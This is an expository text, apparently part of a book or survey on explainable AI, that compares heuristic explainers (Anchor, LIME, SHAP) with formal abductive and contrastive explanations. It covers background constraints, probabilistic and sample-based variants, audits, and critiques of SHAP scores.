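Anchor is designed to find rules with at least 95% precision, while XPlainer tests whether a rule always holds. A rule with exactly 95% precision meets Anchor's specification but fails XPlainer's test, so high failure rates are unsurprising and don't show that Anchor falls short of its own specification.

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) defends the test by quoting the original Anchor paper's definition, in which changes to the remaining feature values "do not matter". If that were literally true, every anchor would be a sufficient set. The definition does suggest this, but the Anchor paper also states the precision threshold, and a reader who knows about it has no reason to expect a proof. The test is most relevant to people who see only the rule. Someone told that a loan was refused "because the credit score was below 650" will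 probably assume that everyone with such a score is refused.

The test is a poorer match for LIME and SHAP, which aren't designed to produce a sufficient set. LIME also needs the number of features to return as an input, and Ignatiev and colleagues set this to the size of an AXp they had already computed for the same decision. Anchor had to determine the length of its rule without this information. This may be why LIME was incorrect less often than Anchor on four of the five datasets, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the two.

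The test also counts every combination of feature values as a possible input, and the results are less negative when impossible ones are excluded.

The researchers who ran these tests had built the competing method, so their results call for some caution. But each explanation judged incorrect comes with a counterexample, which anyone can run through the model to see whether the class changes. The code is public, and most of the datasets came from Anchor. Bias could more easily have entered through the choice of the whole-space test as the standard, because formal explanations pass it by definition.

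### Other tests

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) came closest to an independent replication in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*. They explained 10,000 decisions of a decision tree on the income data and found that about 87% of Anchor's rules had exceptions somewhere in the feature space. Most of the remaining rules contained unnecessary conditions. The 87% figure is close to the 80.5% for boosted trees, although the models were different and these rules could include conditions such as "income at most 500".

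Geng and colleagues looked for exceptions with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate inputs by trial and error, instead of a solver. This search can miss exceptions, but any it finds are real, so the true failure rate may be higher than 87%. They were also promoting their own method. Its two main versions had no failures on the income data, but between 1% and 23% of their rules failed on two neural networks, where the search was less reliable.

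They also tested Anchor on made-up classifiers that each consisted of a single rule, so they knew the right answer in advance. When the hidden rule had two conditions, 61.7% of Anchor's rules held without exception. When it had six, only 7.8% did. This supports the explanation suggested by the sizes in the boosted-tree study, that Anchor does well when a decision depends on very few features and badly when it depends on many.

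*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) compares Anchor's rules with each other instead of checking them against the model. It repeats the original Anchor experiments, with the same three datasets and four types of model, and looks for pairs of rules that overlap but predict different classes. An input in the overlap can have only one class, so at least one of the two rules must be wrong about it. These conflicts, which Anchor's creators had thought unlikely, occurred for every combination of dataset and model. They were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

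Newer tests on neural networks give similar results. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked Anchor's explanations of 100 images from each of three collections. The explanations were sufficient for 25% of the handwritten digits, 3% of the small photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. The features only had to be sufficient for images within a fixed distance of the original, so the failures can't be blamed on inputs very unlike it. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that on every one of its benchmarks, fewer than 20% of Anchor's explanations could be verified as sufficient, and that on two of them Anchor returned no explanation for most inputs. Neural network verifiers often use approximate bounds and can fail to confirm a sufficient set, so such figures may be somewhat too low.

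Anchor was much faster in the image tests. It took about half a second to explain a digit's classification, while the formal method of Bassan and colleagues took two minutes. For a traffic sign, Anchor took 0.14 seconds and the formal method took nearly three hours.

Both studies introduced a rival to Anchor. No team without its own method to promote seems to have repeated the boosted-tree experiment. Some recent comparisons don't measure correctness. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchor with formal explanations of linear models only on size and speed, on the grounds that the formal ones are correct by construction.

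Marques-Silva and colleagues, who work on formal explanations, report the mildest result. They listed all the AXps for decisions of naive Bayes classifiers and compared the features that appeared most often with those that Anchor and SHAP picked, using census data and a collection of spam emails. The overlap was usually large, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's rule contained none of the common features. An explanation can thus fail to guarantee the decision and still direct attention to features that matter, as "no milk" and "no fins" do for the pit viper. For these classifiers, however, explanations with a guarantee were much faster to compute. An AXp took a few tens of microseconds, while Anchor averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP averaged 99.58.

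## Which inputs should an explanation have to hold for?

A rule fails the whole-space test if any combination of feature values breaks it, even a combination that no real input has. For example, the census data used in many of these experiments has one column for marital status and another for a person's place in the household, such as husband, wife or child. Its feature space therefore includes unmarried husbands, and an impossible input like this can still refute one of Anchor's rules.

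Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to formal explanations in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, although several of them helped to invent the method. Impossible inputs make AXps longer than necessary, because an AXp has to hold for them too. They also make some CXps meaningless, because the only input that shows a change of class may be one that can't exist.

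Researchers have tried using rules to exclude impossible inputs, tolerating a small share of exceptions, and requiring the explanation to hold only for a sample of inputs. For neural networks, they often require it to hold only for inputs near the instance being explained.

### Excluding inputs with rules

Let φ (phi) be a formula that is true for possible inputs and false for impossible ones. Both definitions then need one extra condition. A set X of features is sufficient under φ if

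```
for every x in the feature space with φ(x) true:
    (x_i = v_i for each feature i in X)  →  κ(x) = c
```

and a set Y is a weak contrastive explanation under φ if

```
there is an x in the feature space with φ(x) true:
    (x_i = v_i for each feature i outside Y)  and  κ(x) ≠ c
```

To compute these explanations, the explainer adds φ to the constraints that describe the classifier and otherwise proceeds as before. AXps and CXps are still each other's minimal hitting sets, since the proof still holds if "input" is replaced with "possible input".

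One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a decision list that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. It uses the first line that applies:

1. If the person is married, predict the higher income.
2. If the person is male and not a husband, predict the lower income.
3. Otherwise, predict the higher income.

For a separated man whose household role is "not in family", the list predicts the lower income, and the only AXp consists of his status, role and sex. Changing any one of the three can change the prediction, so each is a CXp by itself. But the only new role that changes the prediction is "husband", and every husband in this data has the status "married", so a separated husband is an impossible input.

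Adding the rule "every husband is married" fixes both problems. Status and sex now form an AXp without role, because a separated man can't be a husband, so line 2 must apply to him. His role alone is no longer a CXp.

Yu and colleagues prove that rules have this effect in general. Every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under φ, because φ can only remove counterexamples. For the same reason, every CXp under φ contains an ordinary CXp, which may have fewer features. Suppose we add a second rule from their paper, "every man who is not in a family is separated". This man's status can then change to "married" only if his role changes too, so status and role together form a CXp and status alone does not.

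### Rules mined from data

Someone has to supply the rules, and *ReasonX* lets users write them by hand as linear constraints. For example, the constraint "years in the job ≤ age" would exclude a 19-year-old with thirty years in the job.

Yu and colleagues extracted rules automatically from training data. They deleted the class column, picked one value of one feature, such as "status = married", and treated it as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then listed rules that predict this value with no exceptions in the data and no unnecessary conditions. They repeated this for the other values and features. They made 62 versions of 24 public datasets by dividing numeric features into four, five or six intervals. Mining took under 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 and produced about 2,000 rules per dataset on average.

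They then explained three kinds of model: decision lists, boosted trees with 25 trees per class, and binarized neural networks. For this they used only rules that mention at most five feature values. The next table gives the average size of the smallest AXp and the smallest CXp for boosted trees:

| Dataset | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
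| Adult income | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending Club loans | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

AXps shrank even more for the neural network on the income data, from 7.5 features to 3.0. In the most extreme cases across all datasets, the smallest AXp fell from 17 features to 2, and the smallest CXp grew from 1 feature to 15.

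The CXp columns are more worrying for users of formal explanations. Without rules, changing one feature was nearly always enough to change the decision, which makes the models look very fragile. On the Lending Club data, the average CXp length doubled once the rules excluded some of those changes. An applicant who received one of the shorter CXps might have learned only about changes that lead to an impossible combination of feature values.

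With the rules, the average time to compute an AXp fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for the neural networks and rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds for the boosted trees.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the whole-space test of LIME, SHAP and Anchor, first with every input counting and then with only the inputs that the mined rules allow. These are the average percentages of explanations that passed:

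| Tool | Model | Every input counts | Only inputs the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | decision list | 6.1 | 31.1 |
| LIME | boosted trees | 38.3 | 60.6 |
| LIME | neural network | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | decision list | 49.5 | 91.7 |
| SHAP | boosted trees | 72.9 | 93.8 |
| SHAP | neural network | 58.9 | 95.0 |
| Anchor | decision list | 24.0 | 73.9 |
| Anchor | boosted trees | 13.9 | 73.0 |
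| Anchor | neural network | 6.6 | 70.1 |

SHAP's pass rate was about 40% on most datasets without rules and about 80% on the vast majority with them. On boosted trees, adding the rules removed roughly two-thirds of Anchor's failures. So a large share of the failures in the earlier tests probably came from inputs that never occur. This counts in favour of the heuristic tools, and it comes from researchers who had been among their harshest critics.

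Still, more than a quarter of Anchor's rules failed on some input that the mined rules allow. LIME and SHAP score every feature, and the test treated all the features whose scores favoured the predicted class as the explanation. This may have contributed to SHAP's lead over Anchor, because a long list of features is more likely to be sufficient than a short rule. The test also counted explanations with unnecessary features as correct, and most of the correct explanations had some.

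The pass rates could only have gone up, because adding a rule, whether true or false, can remove counterexamples but cannot create them.

### When a rule is false

A mined rule has no exceptions in the training data, but it may have some elsewhere. On data held back from mining, the average rule was correct for about 99% of rows. But there are many rules, and if 2,000 of them were each wrong for 0.9% of rows, the average row would break 18. The errors are probably concentrated in a minority of rows that describe unusual but real people.

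The rule "every man who is not in a family is separated" is true of the six rows that Yu and colleagues print as an illustration. If the solver assumes this rule, sex and role form an AXp for the separated man, in effect "male and not in a family, so lower income". But the rule is false in general, because a married man may live apart from his family. The decision list predicts the higher income for such a man, so the explanation fails for him even though the solver's proof from the rule is valid.

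The result is stranger when the explanation is for the married man himself, because the rules allow no input with his combination of sex, role and status. The solver therefore finds no counterexample to any claim about people like him, so these three features "guarantee" both the higher income and the lower one. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, avoid this by defining explanations only for instances that satisfy the constraints, which leaves the man without an explanation.

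A practical safeguard is to show users which rules an explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues remove the rules one at a time and keep a rule only if the explanation fails without it. The user can then read a short list instead of two thousand rules, and reject the explanation if a listed rule is wrong.

### Explanations that come from the rules

True rules can also cause problems. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that reads only one yes-or-no feature, and a rule that this feature is "yes" exactly when at least half of the other features are. If there are 20 others and every feature is "yes", any ten of the others guarantee the class. The decision then has 184,756 AXps consisting only of features the classifier never reads, plus one consisting of the feature it does read.

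These AXps are correct by definition, but they describe the world as much as the classifier. A bank could tell a customer that a decision followed from facts its model had ignored. This matters most when the customer suspects discrimination and wants to know what the model used.

A rule can even turn a feature that counts against the decision into an AXp. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the class is the majority value of three features. Two are "yes" and the third is "no", so the class is "yes". Suppose we know that whenever the third feature is "no", the other two are "yes". The third feature's "no" is then an AXp for the class "yes".

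Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping only the explanations with the widest coverage. They reject an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and some more. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both AXps. Since only women can be pregnant in this example, "woman" applies to everyone "pregnant" does and to others too, so only "woman" remains. The same test reduces the 184,757 explanations above to one.

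The extra condition makes the computation harder. Finding an ordinary AXp under constraints still takes one solver call per feature, but checking that no other explanation has wider coverage means showing that for every rival set, there is some way in which it fails. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᴾ-complete, where Π₂ᴾ is the complement of Σ₂ᴾ, the class behind the difficulty of finding smallest AXps. Using background knowledge faithfully can therefore take much more computation than adding a few clauses to a formula would suggest.

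### Sufficient with high probability

Another response is to stop insisting on no exceptions. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, define a set S of features as sufficient with probability at least δ if

```
number of inputs that match the instance on S and get class c
-------------------------------------------------------------  ≥  δ
number of inputs that match the instance on S
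```

When δ is 1, this is the ordinary definition of a sufficient set. A probabilistic AXp is a passing set with no smaller passing set inside it.

In one example, a decision tree has three features and 32 possible inputs. One AXp for the chosen instance contains features 1 and 3. Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 inputs, 15 of which get the same class as the instance. If δ is 0.93, feature 3 is enough by itself, since 15/16 is 0.9375. Counting is easy in a tree because each input reaches exactly one leaf, and the number of inputs that reach a leaf is the product of the number of values left for each feature.

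Lower values of δ allow shorter explanations, but adding a feature can now make a passing set fail, as happened when x1 = 0 was added to the rule "x3 = 1" in the running example. This happens because the rule's precision of 7/8 is an average. Among the inputs with x3 = 1, the share in class 1 is 3/4 when x1 = 0 and 1 when x1 = 1. Our instance has x1 = 0, so fixing x1 lowers the precision to 3/4. The same can happen with any feature whose values have different shares, since at least one value's share must be below the average.

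This undermines the deletion algorithm, which relies on the fact that a feature it can't drop now will never become droppable later. Suppose a classifier has two features, each of which can be red, green, blue or white. The class is 1 if both are blue or neither is. For the instance with both features blue:

| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Share in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 100% |
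| either one alone | 4 | 25% |
| none | 16 | 62.5% |

With δ at 0.6, the algorithm can't remove either feature on its own, so it returns both, even though the empty set also passes. The returned set is only locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed, though removing several at once might work.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were also subset-minimal. They therefore settle for local minimality and estimate the share by approximate model counting or by sampling. For binarized neural networks, this made explanations between one-third and two-thirds shorter than ordinary AXps. For classifiers in general, finding the exact smallest passing set is hard for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines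 searching with counting. Izza, Huang and colleagues expect such problems to stay beyond the reach of automated reasoners.

The share in the definition is the same quantity as an anchor's precision, but calculated with different weights on the inputs. (For a probabilistic AXp, δ is the threshold; in Anchor, the threshold is τ, and δ is the allowed probability of a sampling error.) The formal definition gives every matching input equal weight, whereas Anchor draws inputs from a distribution based on data. The two can therefore favour different rules, as we saw with "x3 = 1" and "x4 = 1" in the running example.

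Weighting all inputs equally is a poor answer to the objection about impossible inputs, because unmarried husbands still count as much as married ones. It can even make an explanation less reliable on real cases than an ordinary AXp, which holds for all inputs, possible or not. Suppose that only 1% of the inputs matching a set can ever occur. The set could pass at δ = 0.95 and still be wrong about every one of those except the instance itself. A probabilistic AXp is only as relevant to real cases as its distribution is realistic. If that distribution is estimated from data, the explanation becomes much like an anchor whose precision is calculated more accurately.

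### Explanations that hold for a sample

An explainer can also ignore every input outside a given sample. A sample of real cases contains no impossible inputs, such as unmarried husbands. Cooper and Amgoud note that using a sample is mathematically the same as adding a constraint that only its inputs are possible. It also limits the computation. With m inputs and n features, finding an AXp takes at most about mn² comparisons, however complicated the model is. For 10,000 inputs and 12 features, that is 1.44 million comparisons.

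Marques-Silva's example of a sample, which we met when comparing costs, has these seven inputs:

| Input | Class |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The two AXps for the last input, {1} and {2,4}, differ a lot in how much evidence supports them. All three inputs with x1 = 1 are in class 1. But only the last input has x2 = 1 and x4 = 1, so the sample can't contain an exception to the rule that such inputs are in class 1.

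The third input, (0, 0, 1, 1), is in class 0. It differs from one of the three class 1 inputs on features 1, 3 and 4, from another on all four features, and from the remaining one on features 1 and 2. The minimal sets among these are {1,3,4} and {1,2}, so the AXps are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The AXp {2,3} gives the rule "x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, so class 0". The input (1, 0, 1, 0) matches both this rule and "x1 = 1, so class 1". Both rules hold on the sample because it doesn't include this input, but the classifier assigns the input only one class, so one of the rules must be wrong for it.

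Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this kind of conflict with animals. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, matches explanations for both classes. They call an explainer coherent if no possible input ever matches explanations for two different classes. Sample-based AXps can be incoherent, but AXps over the whole feature space are always coherent, because an input that matched two of them for different classes would need to have two classes.

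Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, show that no clever choice of explanations can fully repair this. Four of the properties they would like an explainer to have are:

- **Feasibility:** each explanation uses only the instance's own feature values.
- **Success:** every instance gets at least one explanation.
- **Irreducibility:** no explanation contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
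- **Coherence:** explanations for different classes never match the same input.

No sample-based explainer can have all four. A sample of four inputs is enough to see why. Let there be two features, each with the values 0, 1 and 2:

| Input | Class |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 |

The only possible explanation for (1, 0) is "x1 = 1". The explanation can't be "x2 = 0", since (2, 0) also has x2 = 0 but belongs to the other class, and adding x2 = 0 to "x1 = 1" is unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the only possible explanation for (0, 1) is "x2 = 1". The input (1, 1) then matches explanations for both classes.

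Something has to give. An explainer could refuse to explain some instances, which gives up success. It could accept the conflict, as ordinary sample-based AXps do. Or it could include extra features. Naming both features of every instance would settle the example, because two inputs of different classes always differ somewhere, but an explanation that lists every feature is hardly an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues describe less extreme versions, which they say are the first to guarantee both success and coherence, and some of them take only polynomial time. I would expect—

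as with any repair that adds features—these explanations to be longer than irreducible ones.

A related difficulty is that enlarging the sample can change an explanation. Suppose the classifier puts (1, 0, 1, 0) in class 0 and we add it to the seven inputs above. The rule "x1 = 1" now has an exception, so {1} is no longer an AXp for (1, 1, 1, 1). Two new AXps, {1,2} and {1,4}, replace it. Someone could therefore get different explanations in January and February from an unchanged model. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer can't avoid such changes if its explanations are feasible and irreducible, have no exceptions in the sample, and exist for every instance.

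### Can outsiders check an explanation?

Samples also limit what people can find out about somebody else's explanations. For example, rejected job applicants who suspect a company of inventing its reasons could pool their applications, the decisions and the explanations, and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many cases such a group would need.

The two researchers again treat an explanation as a region paired with a simple classifier. An explanation is bad if its simple classifier disagrees with the real one on more than a chosen share of the region. The group wants to estimate how often the company's explanations are bad, but it sees only cases drawn at random from the usual population.

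The number of cases the group needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers, because a case provides evidence about an explanation only if it falls inside that explanation's region. If a region covers one applicant in a million, the group must pool about a million applications to expect even one other person in it. With too few cases, any method the group uses will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some classifier and set of explanations. This holds even for explanations as simple as anchors. A matching upper bound shows that the audit is feasible when the regions are large.

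The region where an explanation holds can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. They consider linear explanations for a point on the outer sphere, each meant to hold in a ball around that point. With d features, any such explanation either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For 20 features, that limit is less than one input in a billion.

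AXps do badly by this measure. An AXp with nine binary features covers one input in 512 if all inputs are equally likely, and one that fixes a continuous feature at an exact value usually covers almost none. Pooled cases would therefore rarely include one that tests the AXp. However, an auditor with access to the model can check an AXp with a single solver call, without other cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than decisions and explanations provide, and most formal explainers need such access too.

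### Inputs that should never arrive

A classifier gives an answer to whatever input it receives. The objection to impossible inputs assumes that nobody will submit one, but an applicant can tick "husband" and "never married" on the same form, by mistake or because this combination gets a better decision. People who construct adversarial examples also have no reason to keep to combinations found in the training data.

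A model's owner can also use unrealistic inputs to deceive an explainer. Yu and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to out-of-distribution attacks, in which the owner makes the model behave well on the artificial inputs these tools generate and differently on real ones. Rare but real inputs also matter, because people like the married man who lives apart from his family have as much right to a correct explanation as anyone else.

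The right set of inputs depends on the purpose. To describe how a model treats ordinary applicants, it makes sense to exclude combinations that no person can have, with the benefit of shorter AXps and more realistic CXps. For a security check, it is safe to exclude only the inputs that the system itself blocks. If the online form rejects unmarried husbands before they reach the classifier, adding that rule shortens the explanations without leaving out any input the classifier could receive. A rule mined from past data is safe for this purpose only if somebody builds it into the form.

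## Do SHAP scores pick out the features that matter to the decision?

Even exact SHAP scores can rank a feature that the decision doesn't depend on above one that it does. In the running example, the exact scores for x1 to x4 are 1/24, −1/12, 1/8 and 7/24. Feature x2 is irrelevant (it belongs to no AXp), but the absolute value of its score is twice that of x1, which is relevant. These scores were computed without sampling, so more sampling can't fix the problem.

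Marques-Silva and several co-authors have argued since 2023 that cases like this make SHAP scores misleading, and have proposed other scores to replace them.

### A score of zero for the only relevant feature

Létoffé and colleagues use a tree with three features. The first two can be 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 1 or 2:

```
x1
├── 1 → class 1   ← the instance
└── 0 → x3
        ├── 0 or 2 → class 0
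        └── 1 → x2
                ├── 0 → class 4
                └── 1 → class 7
```

The instance is (1, 1, 2). An input gets class 1 exactly when x1 = 1, so {1} is the only AXp and the only CXp. SHAP, however, gives x1 a score of zero:

| Features already known | E without x1 | E with x1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
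| x3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Learning x1 lowers the guess in the first two rows and raises it in the last two, and the weighted changes cancel, so x1 gets a score of 0. The two irrelevant features get scores of 1/12 and −1/2. Feature 3 has the largest score in absolute value, −1/2, because learning that x3 = 2 rules out classes 4 and 7, which lowers the average a lot.

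One weakness of this example is that it treats the class labels as numbers. If 4 and 7 are only names, their average means nothing. Marques-Silva shows that renaming them 2 and 3 changes the scores to about 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, which puts x1 first. One could call this a fault in SHAP or a misuse of it. People usually apply SHAP to a probability or another quantity that is meaningful as a number. If the output is instead 1 for "same class as the instance" and 0 for "another class", the scores for this tree are 1/2, 0 and 0, as they should be. Marques-Silva calls this change an initial compromise because it doesn't help with two-class models. The running example's output already has this form, and feature 2 still has a higher score than feature 1.

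The objection about labels doesn't apply to regression models, whose outputs are real quantities. In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, the output is 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. The instance is (1, 1), and again only x1 is relevant. The average output is 3/4. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it after x2 lowers the average by 1/4, so the SHAP score of x1 is 0, while the irrelevant x2 scores 1/4.

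A score of exactly zero requires a coincidence in the numbers, but x2 would still wrongly outscore x1 if the output for x1 = 1 were any other number between 1/2 and 3/2.

Nor does the problem come from sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé and colleagues give a family of functions that are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In one of them, both features range from 0 to 2 and the output is:

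| | x1 ≤ 1 | x1 ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 1 | x1 | x1 + (x1 − 1) |
| x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + 7(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) | x1 + (x1 − 1)(2 − x2) |

The instance is (1, 1). When x1 = 1, all four formulas give 1, so x2 can't affect the output. But the averages are the same as in the previous example, and so are the scores, 0 and 1/4.

### How common is it?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every possible classifier with four yes-or-no features and two classes, apart from the two that always give the same answer. That left 65,534 classifiers. The table shows how many of them have each problem for at least one input:

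| Problem | Share of classifiers |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% |

A classifier counts as affected if even one of its 16 possible inputs is a bad case, so the share of decisions affected must be lower than the share of classifiers. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary assignments of outputs to inputs that nobody would get by training on data. The figures show the problem isn't confined to a few contrived examples, but they don't measure how often SHAP users will encounter it.

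The scores in this experiment assume that all inputs are equally likely. A more realistic distribution doesn't necessarily help. When x1 = 0 in 95% of inputs in the running example, feature 2 outranks the relevant features 1 and 3.

Marques-Silva and Huang's example belongs in the last row of the table. The class is 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The instance (0, 0, 0, 0) has class 0, and its only AXp is {2,3,4}. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but it has a SHAP score of 0.172, and the other three features have scores of −0.120 each.

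Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the criticism to features and classes with more than two values. As further support, they prove that a minimal set of changes that alters the decision never includes an irrelevant feature. This is hardly independent evidence, because such a set is a CXp and no CXp contains an irrelevant feature.

### What a SHAP score does measure

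SHAP's defenders can reply that Lundberg and Lee defined the scores to divide the difference between an instance's output and the average output among the features, not to identify relevant features. The scores divide this difference correctly in all of the critics' examples. In the example above with the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), all three inputs in class 1 have x1 = 0, so learning that x1 = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score of feature 1 reflects that its value makes class 1 more likely, even though this instance is in class 0.

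An irrelevant feature can also affect how easily a decision can change. In the running example, changing x4 alone changes the class only because x2 = 0. So the negative score of x2 reflects a real property of the classifier that a list of relevant features omits.

Much of the dispute is about the word "influence". Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers before SHAP existed, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang quote this and argue that SHAP lacks this property. But the mathematical condition behind it applies only to features that never change the average prediction, whichever other feature values are known. Feature 2 of the running example does change that average, so it has influence under this condition, though not in the sense Marques-Silva and Huang use.

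Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection that the two measures are simply different by arguing that a feature should have no importance if it plays no part in keeping or changing the decision. This view is reasonable, and a loan applicant reading a list of scores would probably share it. But it doesn't show an error in SHAP's mathematics, and Marques-Silva himself says that the theory of Shapley values is sound. He objects to using average outputs as the quantity to be divided among the features.

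Some users admit SHAP's limitations but defend it by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defense, which cites SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to discoveries reported in journals such as *Science*, and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and call for the most significant conclusions based on SHAP to be reassessed. They are right about popularity, but a hypothesis that SHAP suggested no longer depends on the scores once an experiment has confirmed it. The case for reassessment is strongest when the ranking itself was the conclusion, for example when a doctor tells a patient which symptoms decided a diagnosis.

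### Counting abductive explanations

One alternative is to score each feature by how many AXps it appears in. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define a feature's formal feature attribution as

```
number of AXps that contain the feature
---------------------------------------
          number of all AXps
```

The running example has the AXps {1,4} and {3,4}, so features 1 to 4 score 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

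Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small boosted-tree model of income. The model predicts an income below $50,000 for a separated salesman who has a bachelor's degree and works at most 40 hours a week. There are two AXps, education with hours and education with marital status. Education is in both, so it scores 1, while hours and marital status are in one each and score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to his household role, which is irrelevant, and neither ranked education first. But the formal scores don't show how close the model came to another answer. If his education and hours are fixed and the other features vary, the model's total can reach −0.0010, and a positive total would have meant the higher income.

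Counting AXps can also produce odd rankings. In the university admissions example, each of the four features appears in two of the three AXps, so all four score 2/3, although good grades and work experience together are enough for admission. Yu and colleagues suggest a weighted version that divides each AXp's weight equally among its features. Grades and experience then score 5/18 each, and the other two features score 4/18 each.

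*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives a more serious example, set in a maze. The classifier accepts a path of 13 moves if it reaches the exit without hitting a wall, and it rejects the path in the example. The last move guarantees rejection whatever the other twelve are, but it appears in only one of the eight AXps, so it scores 1/8, the lowest of any relevant move. The eleventh move does not guarantee rejection by itself, but it appears in five AXps, so it scores 5/8. The weighted version of the score still ranks the eleventh move first.

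Exact scores require all the AXps, and there can be a huge number of them. Finding the CXps first doesn't help much. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove that computing the scores from a complete list of CXps is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two features. They treat the features as points and the CXps as lines between them. An AXp is then a minimal set of points that touches every line, and counting such sets is a known #P-complete problem.

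In their experiments, they explained 75 decisions of boosted-tree models on images and short texts, after shrinking the images to 10 by 10 pixels. Exact scores took 54 minutes on average when the algorithm searched for AXps directly, and over five hours when it searched for CXps and collected AXps along the way. But the slower search gave better early estimates, because the first AXps it found were more varied. Their new method starts with the slower search and switches to the direct one when recent CXps become much smaller than the AXps or settle at a steady size. It took 58 minutes on average, and users can stop it at any time and take the scores so far. These early scores are only estimates, and because the AXps found by then aren't a random sample of the full list, it is hard to say how far off the scores might be.

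The time needed to list every explanation varies widely between problems. For the automata that Cuartas Granada and colleagues studied, it averaged 19 to 24 seconds in the runs that finished, depending on the method. About a thousand of the maze problems reached the ten-minute limit.

### Shapley values without averages

The other repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes the function it is applied to. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output, E(S), with a function that is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. They call the results corrected SHAP scores.

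If we fix the features one at a time, one of them makes the fixed set sufficient. Each feature's score is the share of possible orders in which it does this. In the running example, feature 4 makes the set sufficient in 16 of the 24 orders and features 1 and 3 in four each, so the scores for features 1 to 4 are 1/6, 0, 1/6 and 2/3. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

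An irrelevant feature can't get any credit. If adding a feature makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains an AXp, and that AXp must include the new feature, since the set wasn't sufficient without it. A relevant feature always gets some credit, because in at least one order of adding the features, it completes an AXp that contains it. This credit can't cancel out the way it did in SHAP's scores, because fixing another feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

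The corrected scores also handle the cases that caused trouble for counting:

| Example and feature | Share of AXps | Corrected SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions: experience, grades | 2/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Admissions: first application, exam | 2/3 each | 1/6 each |
| Maze: last move | 1/8 | 0.41 |
| Maze: eleventh move | 5/8 | 0.24 |

The numbers used to represent the classes no longer affect the scores, because the calculation depends only on whether the class stays the same. In the three-feature tree, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0.

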